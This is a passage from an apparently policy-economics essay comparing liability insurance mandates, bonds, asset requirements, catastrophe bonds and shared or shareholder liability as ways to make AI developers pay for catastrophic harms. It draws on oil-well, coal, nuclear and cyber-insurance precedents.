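| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

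Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal technical standards were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But they fell further in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks there over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois, so closures alone do not explain the difference. Underreporting by privately insured owners also seems unlikely to explain it, because inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day.

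This is good evidence that risk-based premiums can make companies more careful. It doesn't show whether mandates do, because owners in all three states had to have cover throughout. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) is more relevant to that question. It argues that insurance can work where fines after a leak do not, because small companies can escape the fines through bankruptcy.

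The lesson for AI is limited because tank leaks were common, cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, and mostly had a well-understood cause, corrosion. Trout counts these studies among the evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but the average leak cost far less than the $100 million he uses to define a catastrophe.

### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and one failure can hit thousands of companies at once. Companies have mostly bought it by choice, so its record is evidence about whether insurers make their customers safer, but not about the effects of a mandate.

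In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) judge that record poor. Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks unless personal data had leaked, so insurers lacked figures on how often other attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

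Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. An insurer that asked for a technical inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and spending more on security did little to lower them. This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that cannot observe care.

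Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they now agree on certain requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm their identity a second way when they log in. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

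Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. Even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, claims came to only 32% of premiums. But this shows only that insurers charged enough in total, which they can do even when their customers are careless. The spread of multi-factor authentication supports his side better, because it suggests that insurers can get customers to adopt a cheap precaution once experts agree that it works. Schwarcz and Wolff note that for advanced AI there is little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

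### Weil's and Trout's designs

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, in an amount that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. This targets small developers with powerful models, whose behaviour a mandate would change most. A requirement based on revenue would miss developers that gave such models away. But developers would need more cover whenever tests revealed a new danger, which gives them a reason to test less thoroughly.

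The required amount could also exceed what insurers are willing to sell, in which case the developer could not lawfully release the model. CSIS observes that many American businesses are already effectively barred from activities they cannot insure. For harms larger than any plausible policy, Weil relies on punitive damages instead in an essay for Noema.

Trout proposes a narrower mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, but each would need at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers would have to cover dangers they usually exclude, such as biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because it would do little to restrain its owner.

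He expects a broader mandate with smaller policies, of around $100 million, to achieve much less. Insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait to see what claims came in. Insurers examine a handful of very large policies much more closely than many small ones, and they cannot wait for data about a risk that might bankrupt them.

Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks few if any would sell much more than $500 million of this cover. He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, as happened with nuclear power. In his 2026 article, Trout puts the mutual first and would threaten or impose a mandate if the industry fails to act.

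Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market, but the broad mandate he opposes would probably bring it more customers than the narrow one.

A $2 billion policy would barely change what the $100 billion developer has at stake, so Trout's case depends on the insurer acting as a regulator, by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those that skip precautions. The insurer would have good reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no financial reason to make one smaller unless the harm could fall below $2 billion, because it would pay the same $2 billion for a $3 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one.

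A mutual has some advantages in this role. If several insurers compete, one that pays for research to make its customers safer may then see rivals offer those customers a lower price. A mutual that covered the whole industry would keep more of the benefit. It could also borrow engineers from its members, who employ most of the people able to judge the risk. Even those sceptical of insurers as regulators accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout notes that most of the best-known successes involve mutuals.

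But the members of this mutual would be the same companies that are racing each other. Trout answers that no single developer would control the board. That would stop one reckless member from weakening the rules, but not a majority that thought the rules slowed them down too much. Trout acknowledges that the mutual might also prefer low standards if courts kept using negligence. Courts often judge care by what is normal in an industry, so a mutual that raised normal practice would expose any member that fell behind to more claims. Partly for this reason, he would combine the mandate with strict liability.

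### Pricing a risk with no history

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the most serious AI risks, because there may never be enough incidents to learn from. Many incidents stay secret, and even the victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI. Insurers would also need experts whom most of them do not employ.

Trout points out that testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave is fairly cheap, whereas nobody could stress-test a nuclear plant that way. Insurers still managed to price nuclear accidents. They estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000 years.

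Trout's other cases are less encouraging. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought about, even very uncertain ones, but not dangers they have overlooked. He wants the mandate to require insurers to search regularly for new threats.

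He also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based only on how widely a developer deploys its systems gives it no reason to make them safer, but it makes deployment more expensive. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, at least 60 times the fair premium in the running example.

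The overcharge could still do some good. Without insurance, the $100 billion developer's total expected cost of a release is $561 million, so it releases a system worth $700 million that society would be better off without. A $200 million premium would stop the release by raising that cost to more than $760 million, but a $120 million premium would not be enough. Such a premium acts as a rough tax on activity, and it falls as heavily on a careful developer as on a careless one.

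### Lawyers and box-ticking

A liability insurer saves money when its customers cause less harm and when victims cannot prove their claims. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers often sent in lawyers soon after an attack to keep information about it out of any later lawsuit. The lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, so insurers lost evidence about which ones worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and to require symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

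Trout accepts that this is a real danger. He would legally require companies to disclose incidents and hold them strictly liable for catastrophes, which would leave less to dispute in court. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent out inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

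Both sides support disclosure. Trout calls California's SB 53 a step in the right direction, and Schwarcz and Wolff praise it for concentrating on reporting instead of liability. They argue that insurers spent two decades failing to collect good data on cyberattacks, and that governments should have required companies to report attacks from the start. On that view, a reporting law should come before an insurance mandate, or at least alongside it.

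### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to the strict liability that would underlie such a mandate. Many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies become liable for every injury their products cause, they will insure against the same losses and pass the cost on in their prices, so the public will pay for two policies. Strict liability might still make AI safer, but people would be worse off if they valued the extra safety at less than the extra cost of insurance.

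This is a serious objection to a mandate that covers everyday injuries, such as harm to a patient from a faulty diagnosis, but it has less force against Trout's narrow mandate. People's own policies would pay for only part of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and their insurers might fail as well. Many victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so its prices would not have reflected their losses.

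The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, warns that insurance probably cannot make companies bear the cost of their risks unless they are liable for the harm. A liability insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, so if the law recognises no claim for some kind of harm, the fair premium for it is zero. The fair premium for human extinction is also zero, because no claims would be paid afterwards.

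## Bonds and minimum asset requirements

A government could require a developer to have enough money of its own instead of making it buy insurance. The simplest version is a minimum asset requirement, which bars companies worth less than a set amount from an activity. A company that qualifies can still spend its money or borrow against it. If it causes harm, its victims have to sue and then compete with its other creditors.

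With a cash bond, the company deposits money in advance. It forfeits the deposit if it causes harm or breaks a specified duty, and its lenders cannot take that money first. With a surety bond, another firm, the surety, promises to pay up to a fixed amount if the company does not. The surety then tries to recover what it paid from the company, which an insurer would not normally do to its own customer. A company that can afford to repay the surety therefore has as much reason to be careful as it would without the bond.

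Suppose the $100 billion developer has to meet a $20 billion requirement. Under all three rules, it would bear the whole loss if it caused $5 billion of harm and lose everything if it caused $1 trillion. In the second case, the rules differ in what they guarantee victims. A cash bond guarantees them $20 billion even if the developer has spent or pledged the rest, while an asset requirement guarantees them nothing. A surety would add $20 billion of its own money, then claim alongside the other creditors on what the developer had left. A surety that feared such a loss would probably demand collateral or refuse the business, so it would rarely guarantee much more than the developer could raise itself.

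### Keeping out the least careful

People with few assets take the least care and have the least reason to avoid an activity that isn't worth its risks. Shavell shows in his 2005 article that an asset requirement can help by excluding them. In his basic model, the requirement doesn't change how careful the remaining people are, and it also excludes some people whose activity would be worthwhile despite their carelessness.

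The running example shows both effects. A developer with $10 billion would leave a 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm, so the expected cost of a release to society would be about $10.2 billion. The developer would expect to pay only $330 million, so it would release a system worth $5 billion. A $50 billion asset requirement would rightly stop that release, but it would also stop the developer from releasing a system worth $15 billion, which would benefit society even after allowing for the risk.

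Shavell proves that some asset requirement is worthwhile if, and only if,

E(g) < p(0)h

Here E(g) is the average gain from the activity, and p(0)h is the expected harm if nobody takes any care. Participants who own nothing would take no care, so society is better off without them if p(0)h exceeds E(g). With a $1 trillion harm and a 10% chance of an accident without care, every asset requirement would be a mistake only if the average system were worth at least $100 billion. If the system could do only $10 million of harm, the figure would be $1 million, and many small developers' products would be worth that much. This is a good reason to apply asset requirements only to dangerous models.

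The best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. A developer with $900 billion would take almost efficient care against the $1 trillion harm, and its remaining carelessness would cost society only about $600,000. Requiring $1 trillion in assets would exclude this developer, which would save that amount but lose the whole net benefit of its systems.

Companies can also raise money to meet a minimum asset requirement. Shavell notes that this justifies setting the requirement higher, because fewer worthwhile activities are lost. In a 1995 model by Pitchford, which Shavell cites, owners respond to the requirement by investing more in their company, which then takes more care because it has more to lose.

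### When an asset rule beats insurance

Shavell finds that if insurers can observe how much care people take, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. The insurance requirement makes people with few assets pay for more of the risk they create, and it admits many people an asset requirement would exclude.

If insurers cannot observe care, an asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with assets of 50 spends 2.49 on care but stops if he has to buy a large policy. Suppose half of a population is like him and the other half has assets of only 20. Taking care would save each person in the poorer half only 1, so they don't do it. An asset requirement of 50 admits only the careful half. No insurance requirement does as well in this example, because a low one admits the careless half, and one high enough to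 keep them out would make the richer half stop taking care.

Insurance can be better than an asset requirement if care makes little difference to the risk. An asset requirement high enough to deter people who gain little from the activity also shuts out poorer people who would gain a lot. Insurance charges each person for the expected harm, so those who gain enough can pay and take part.

Insurers may be unable to judge AI developers' precautions, which favours a minimum asset requirement, provided that richer developers are more careful. That link between wealth and care is less certain than in Shavell's model because the richest developers compete with each other.

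### Texas oil wells

Oil companies are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, but a bankrupt company may leave the job to the state. A 2001 Texas law required all operators to post a bond or similar security. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to measure how the chance of avoiding liability through bankruptcy had affected the industry.

The rule took effect for each company at its annual licence renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare similar companies that came under the rule at different times. The price of compliance depended on risk. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers considered a driller's safety record and whether it could cover environmental costs.

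Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives the share of companies that left the industry each year, counting years from March to February.

| Size of company | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

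Boomhower puts the damage from one abandoned well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though he warns that this figure rests on strong assumptions. The smallest companies had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so a single abandoned well could easily make one of them judgment-proof.

Companies that left after the rule took effect abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25% per lease, and well blowouts by 69% per active drilling rig. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a 51% fall in blowouts. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exit, because Boomhower could not use the staggered renewal dates and instead compared periods before and after the law passed.

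Most of the production that small companies gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and it may have been costing society more than it was worth. The small companies that stayed also improved, which an asset requirement alone would not achieve in Shavell's model. Risk-based prices probably contributed to this improvement.

The rule did not end the problem. Bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells in April 2026, up 37% in a year. One reason may be that owners can pass on their obligations by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-value American wells are especially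 likely to pass to low-value companies, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly escape its obligations by selling an ageing model to a company with no money, unless the original bond stayed in force after the sale.

### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

American coal companies have to restore the land they mine and guarantee that they can pay for it. Federal law lets states accept a self-bond as that guarantee. *Proposed Rulemaking for Self-Bonding and Financial Assurance*, from the federal mining regulator OSMRE, describes a self-bond as a legally binding corporate promise without a separate surety or collateral. Only companies that pass certain financial tests qualify, so a self-bond works much like a minimum asset requirement.

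Self-bonds totalled about $3.86 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Register (2016). *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* reports that companies in bankruptcy held $2.4 billion of that. Three of the country's largest coal companies, Peabody, Arch and Alpha, had all sought bankruptcy protection as demand for coal fell. The tests for self-bonding did little to identify companies at risk of bankruptcy. Wyoming approved Arch for self-bonding again in September 2015, four months before the company filed for bankruptcy (American Geosciences Institute, 2016).

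Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that only $75 million of Arch's $485 million in self-bonded obligations was secured in the bankruptcy proceedings, and only $61 million of Alpha's $411 million. Several states claimed they had no duty to enforce the bonding rules while the cases continued, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy.

The bill "nearly fell" on taxpayers, according to Wyoming Public Media (2018), but did not reach them. Alpha, for example, left bankruptcy after agreeing to replace its self-bonds with conventional security. In 2016 the regulator advised states to accept no new self-bonds until at least 2021, but it could not abolish them. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, concluded that removing the risk would require a change in the law.

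A financial test measures what a company owns on one date, and the money may be gone by the time someone needs it. Coal companies failed together because they all depended on the same market. AI developers could also fail together in a market crash, and a catastrophe might itself destroy most of the value that let a developer pass the test.

### What a bond would add for AI

A cash bond avoids this problem because the deposit does not lose value when the company does. It would also reserve part of a developer's cash for victims while the company spent the rest.

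But a company cannot deposit more than it can raise. If its assets are y and the harm is h, a bond can secure payment of at most y, leaving h − y uncovered. In the basic model, depositing everything it had would not make the $100 billion developer more careful, because it already stood to lose everything.

A bond improves deterrence if the owners could otherwise take their money out before victims claimed it. If they could withdraw all but $10 billion of the developer's $100 billion, the developer would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. Locking up the full amount would bring that back down to 0.1%.

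But locking up money is expensive. If a developer could earn 10% a year by investing in its own business and receives 4% on its deposit, a $20 billion cash bond costs it $1.2 billion a year. That is about 70 times the fair premium for $20 billion of insurance in the running example. Unlike a risk-based premium, this cost would not fall if the developer became safer.

A developer could instead post a bond that it would lose if it broke a specific duty, as drillers and miners do. It might forfeit $1 billion for failing to report a serious incident or for releasing a model without agreed tests. A government could collect this money before a catastrophe, so the bond could still deter developers from risking disasters that no court would survive. But a regulator would have to choose duties that make AI safer and notice when a developer broke them.

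### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds use investors' money, so they could make more money available to victims than a developer owns. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that large AI incidents might create a market for them, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) set out a detailed design.

Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a regular sum, the coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use some or all of the investors' money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent safety index, so that safer developers paid less. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of this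 cover as a condition of a licence.

Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion harm.

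The effect on care would also be small at first. If the catastrophe happens, the investors lose their principal but the developer loses nothing extra, so its only added incentive comes from the coupon. A developer paying $10 million a year could save at most that much a year by becoming safer, but the $100 billion developer would need to spend another $230 million to reach efficient care.

The bond's terms also have to define a catastrophe. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

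- A court award would be accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some limit, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm.
- A threshold for losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful.

One reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry. Another asked how the second kind of trigger would treat money that an AI system controlled through a person.

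An AI catastrophe would probably also lower the value of investors' shares, so investors would want a higher return than they get for covering hurricanes. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not judge the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers know far more than investors, and that someone would still have to carry out costly assessments before a bond could be sold. It adds that these bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Weil is one of the report's many authors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

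Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar bond for the misbehaviour of current AI systems. In a simplified version of their model, with investors who care only about average returns, the bond must pay

R = r / (1 − q)

where r is what a safe investment repays per dollar and q is the chance that investors lose everything. If a safe investment earns 4%, a bond with a 2% chance of loss must pay about 6.1%, and one with a 10% chance about 15.6%. The investors in the full model dislike risk, so they demand more. Developers can therefore raise money more cheaply by making their systems safer or easier to understand.

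Each developer would choose its own trigger. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to penalise weak definitions, but the formula implies that investors will accept a low return if the trigger is too narrow, because their money is safe when it almost never applies. Victims would then get almost no protection, so a regulator would have to set the trigger, or at least a minimum standard for it.

### Small and open-weight developers

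A $20 billion asset requirement would exclude nearly every AI start-up. Experience in Texas suggests that losing some companies can be worthwhile, because the drillers that left had been doing disproportionate damage. Their departure probably didn't raise oil prices much, since small drillers sell into a huge market. In AI, however, three companies' models already account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Removing smaller rivals could raise prices and make more customers depend on the same few models, so a fault in one model would do more harm. But fewer developers might also race each other less.

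Open-weight developers would find a minimum asset requirement especially hard to meet, since they cannot borrow against benefits that go to their users. The requirement could therefore block a model whose benefits exceed its risks, but it could also block a model that is too dangerous to release and whose developer could pay for almost none of the damage.

A bond for an open-weight model also has no natural end date. Texas can release a driller's bond once the driller has plugged its wells, but a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Returning the deposit after ten years would leave later victims unprotected, and keeping it forever would make the bond as costly as a permanent tax. A foreign developer with no business in the country could avoid the requirement by putting its model online from abroad.

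## Making rivals, owners and lenders pay the excess

A developer can't post a bond larger than its own wealth, but other people profit from its work, and some of them could afford to pay more. The law could make a developer's rivals, shareholders, parent company or bank pay for the excess harm. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. For example, an employer has to pay when its delivery driver hits someone. The employer usually has more money than the driver, and it also decides whom to hire, how to train them and when to sack them.

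An employer that is liable for its driver's crashes can compensate the victims, and it can prevent crashes because it controls the driver. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) finds the same condition in earlier economic models, where making a third party liable can improve care if that party can control the injurer, but can reduce care if it can't.

### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would cover the remaining damages between them. He bases the proposal on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed.

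Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was. A formula might estimate this from the computing power the firm uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses formulas that estimate risk to set what each bank pays.

Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them causes $1 trillion of harm. It pays $100 billion and its rivals pay $400 billion, so victims receive half of what they are owed instead of a tenth. This would bankrupt all five companies, which a government might well refuse to allow. A $200 billion accident would be more manageable, because with equal shares each rival would owe $25 billion and the victims would be paid in full.

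The developer that caused the harm still loses only its own $100 billion, so the rule gives it no new reason to be careful. Any extra care has to come from its rivals. If all five behaved like one company with $500 billion to lose, then under the earlier probability function they would spend another $161 million on care and cut that developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02%. If the rivals have no influence over the developer, the chance stays at 0.1%.

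In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects that AI developers would find ways to influence each other if they had to help pay for each other's accidents. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for keeping AI systems under control. A developer earns little from a tool that its rivals can copy, but it would gain by giving the tool away if that prevented accidents it would have to help pay for. Friedman also points to large American law firms, which compete for clients but insure themselves through mutuals. AI developers could do the same and offer more cover to members that took more precautions.

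### Free-riding, collusion and careful firms

Each rival would prefer someone else to do the monitoring. If just one of the four put pressure on the risky developer, the two companies would together have $200 billion at stake, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 0.05%. The other three would benefit without spending anything. With so few companies, an agreement to share the cost is plausible, but the companies would also have to let competitors inspect their most valuable secrets.

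Agreements between competitors can also hurt customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) lists limits on output, division of markets and exchange of information among the antitrust concerns that cooperation on safety might raise. If five developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, they might prevent an accident, but they would also avoid six months of competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive under existing American law, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, but he suggests adding an explicit exemption to the statute. An exemption would remove a reason not to cooperate, though it would also make a cartel easier to disguise. The members would have to pay for small newcomers' accidents, so they would have a financial reason to keep out all such newcomers, even those that weren't dangerous.

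Friedman's formula is meant to reward careful firms, but it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size. A company that spent $461 million on precautions would owe the same share as one of equal size that spent nothing. The formula would also give even the most careful developer in the industry a reason to shrink. Inspections could provide better information if inspectors could tell which precautions worked.

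The rule must also set the point at which rivals start paying. Friedman's simplest answer is that the responsible firm must exhaust its own money first, which preserves its incentive to be careful. He worries that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. The alternatives he considers include a fixed sum after which rivals start paying.

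A low threshold would be dangerous. If rivals started paying after the first $20 billion, the $100 billion developer would behave as if it had only $20 billion to lose, and would leave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, five times as high as before. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay, which would restore much of its incentive to be careful. He also argues that firms will watch their rivals more closely if they expect them to become reckless. That is possible, but this argument again relies on the monitoring that the scheme has to produce.

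### Price-Anderson, the nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators already pay for each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and guaranteed that some money would be available to victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the payments work:

| Source of money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | The insurer of the plant that had the accident |
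| Retrospective premiums | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in all | The operators of all 95 covered reactors |
| 5% surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor | The same operators |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

The private insurance is cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators pay the retrospective premiums only after an accident causes damages above $500 million, and none has yet. The most expensive accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

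After a larger accident, no operator would have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. This protects operators from bankruptcy, but victims might wait more than six years for the full $15 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. The Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. For a similar American accident, the Congressional Research Service calculates a cap of $47.8 billion, which would leave more than $42 billion for Congress to consider.

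Under Price-Anderson, the responsible company pays less than it would under Friedman's scheme. Operators owe the same retrospective premium for every reactor, including the one that had the accident. An operator with a single reactor could cause $16.3 billion of harm and pay about 1% of it, plus its insurance premiums, even if it could afford more. The loss of its own plant may be its strongest financial reason to avoid a meltdown.

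The Act also requires less of small reactors. Under the rules in early 2025, a planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors would have required at most $74 million of insurance and no retrospective premiums, because each reactor was below 100 megawatts. A law that applied only to AI developers above a computing-power threshold would have the same weakness.

Nuclear operators monitor each other. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects plants and shares safety practices, and operators must belong to INPO to be members of their property insurance mutual. Trout recounts that after one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, forcing out the chief executive and chief operating officer.

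This shows that an industry can police itself, but is weaker evidence that shared liability makes it do so. Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, and the industry founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout himself emphasises peer pressure, the fear that one accident would destroy public trust in every plant, and the constant threat of tougher regulation. Most American utilities at the time also served separate areas, so they lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

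### Trout's proposal and the subsidy charge

Trout proposed in 2024 that AI law should copy the nuclear regime's main features. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not its suppliers or customers.

Exclusive liability conflicts with the idea of finding more people to pay. Trout favors it because insurers can commit more money to a risk if the same accident can't produce claims against a dozen of their other customers. It also saves the cost of suing everyone involved. But a chip supplier or business customer that could have prevented the harm would then face no liability for failing to do so.

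The cap is the most disputed part of Price-Anderson. Critics call it an unjustified subsidy because it lowers operators' insurance costs and shields them from the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, and probably get it faster than they would by suing.

Trout answers that every company's liability is already limited to what it can pay. If lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and require insurance up to the cap, victims benefit and the company has more reason to be careful. The argument is sound, but the effect depends on the size of the cap. The nuclear industry's $16.3 billion cap would reduce what the $100 billion developer stands to lose by more than four-fifths and raise its chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

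If liability were capped at $200 billion and fully covered by an insurer who could observe the developer's care, the chance would fall to 0.05%. The public would still bear $400 million of expected harm above the cap, which is a subsidy in the critics' sense, but without the scheme it would bear $900 million.

Trout suspects that raising a cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, because he doubts that spending more would do much more to prevent rare disasters. In the running example, extra spending does help, and a developer with the full $1 trillion at stake would spend another $161 million and cut the remaining risk by four-fifths. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for advanced AI. Insurers would also struggle to provide $200 billion of coverage. For harms that no insurer could cover, Trout would turn to the government,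 which could charge developers for the risk in advance.

### Shareholders without limited liability

Legislatures could make shareholders liable for damages the company can't pay to accident victims, while keeping limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed this in 1991. Each shareholder would owe a part of the unpaid damages in proportion to their shareholding, so if one couldn't pay, the others wouldn't owe more.

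For a company with a high market value, individual shareholders' bills could be small. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of harm and paid $200 billion itself, someone who had bought $1,000 of its shares at the price on its first day of trading would lose the $1,000 and owe about $457 more. If the harm were $16 trillion, they would owe about $9,000 more.

The main benefit of making shareholders pay the excess would come before any accident, because investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous company and its managers would have a reason to make it safer. If courts could collect only half the excess from shareholders, the $100 billion developer would act as if it had $550 billion at stake, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 0.1% to 0.018%. Elon Musk's fortune would also count towards what his companies could pay.

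The hard part would be collecting the money from shareholders. Courts would have to pursue millions of people, many of them abroad and many holding shares through funds. Shareholders might sell at the first sign of trouble, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that claims were very likely. Wealthy investors could still let people whom courts can't reach own the risky shares, or lend the company money instead of buying its shares. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks faced a milder version of this rule, under which they could owe an additional sum, up to the face value of their shares, if the bank failed.

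### Parent companies

A parent company is easier to sue than a million small shareholders, and it has more control over its subsidiary. The usual arguments for limited liability are also weaker here. Limited liability lets ordinary people buy a few shares without supervising the managers, but a parent that owns a whole subsidiary can supervise its managers.

American courts sometimes hold an owner responsible for a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts generally want evidence of abuse, such as an owner who treats the company's bank account as its own. It is rarely enough that the company has too little money. If Alphabet moved its AI work into a separate company with few assets and kept proper accounts, victims might not be able to reach Alphabet's money.

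Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happens when parent companies gain this protection. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and some federal appeals courts used to hold a parent responsible if it could control the subsidiary that ran the site. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), holding that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility directly.

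The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country and left it much the same in others, so Akey and Appel could compare the two. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two areas. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and production methods that reduce pollution. Output didn't rise, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity.

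The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as the theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts. This is some of the best evidence that making owners liable improves care, because a court, not the companies, made the change. But the evidence concerns routine pollution with a known clean-up process. A parent company can see how much waste its factory buries much more easily than it can judge whether a new AI model is safe.

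### Why lender liability might backfire

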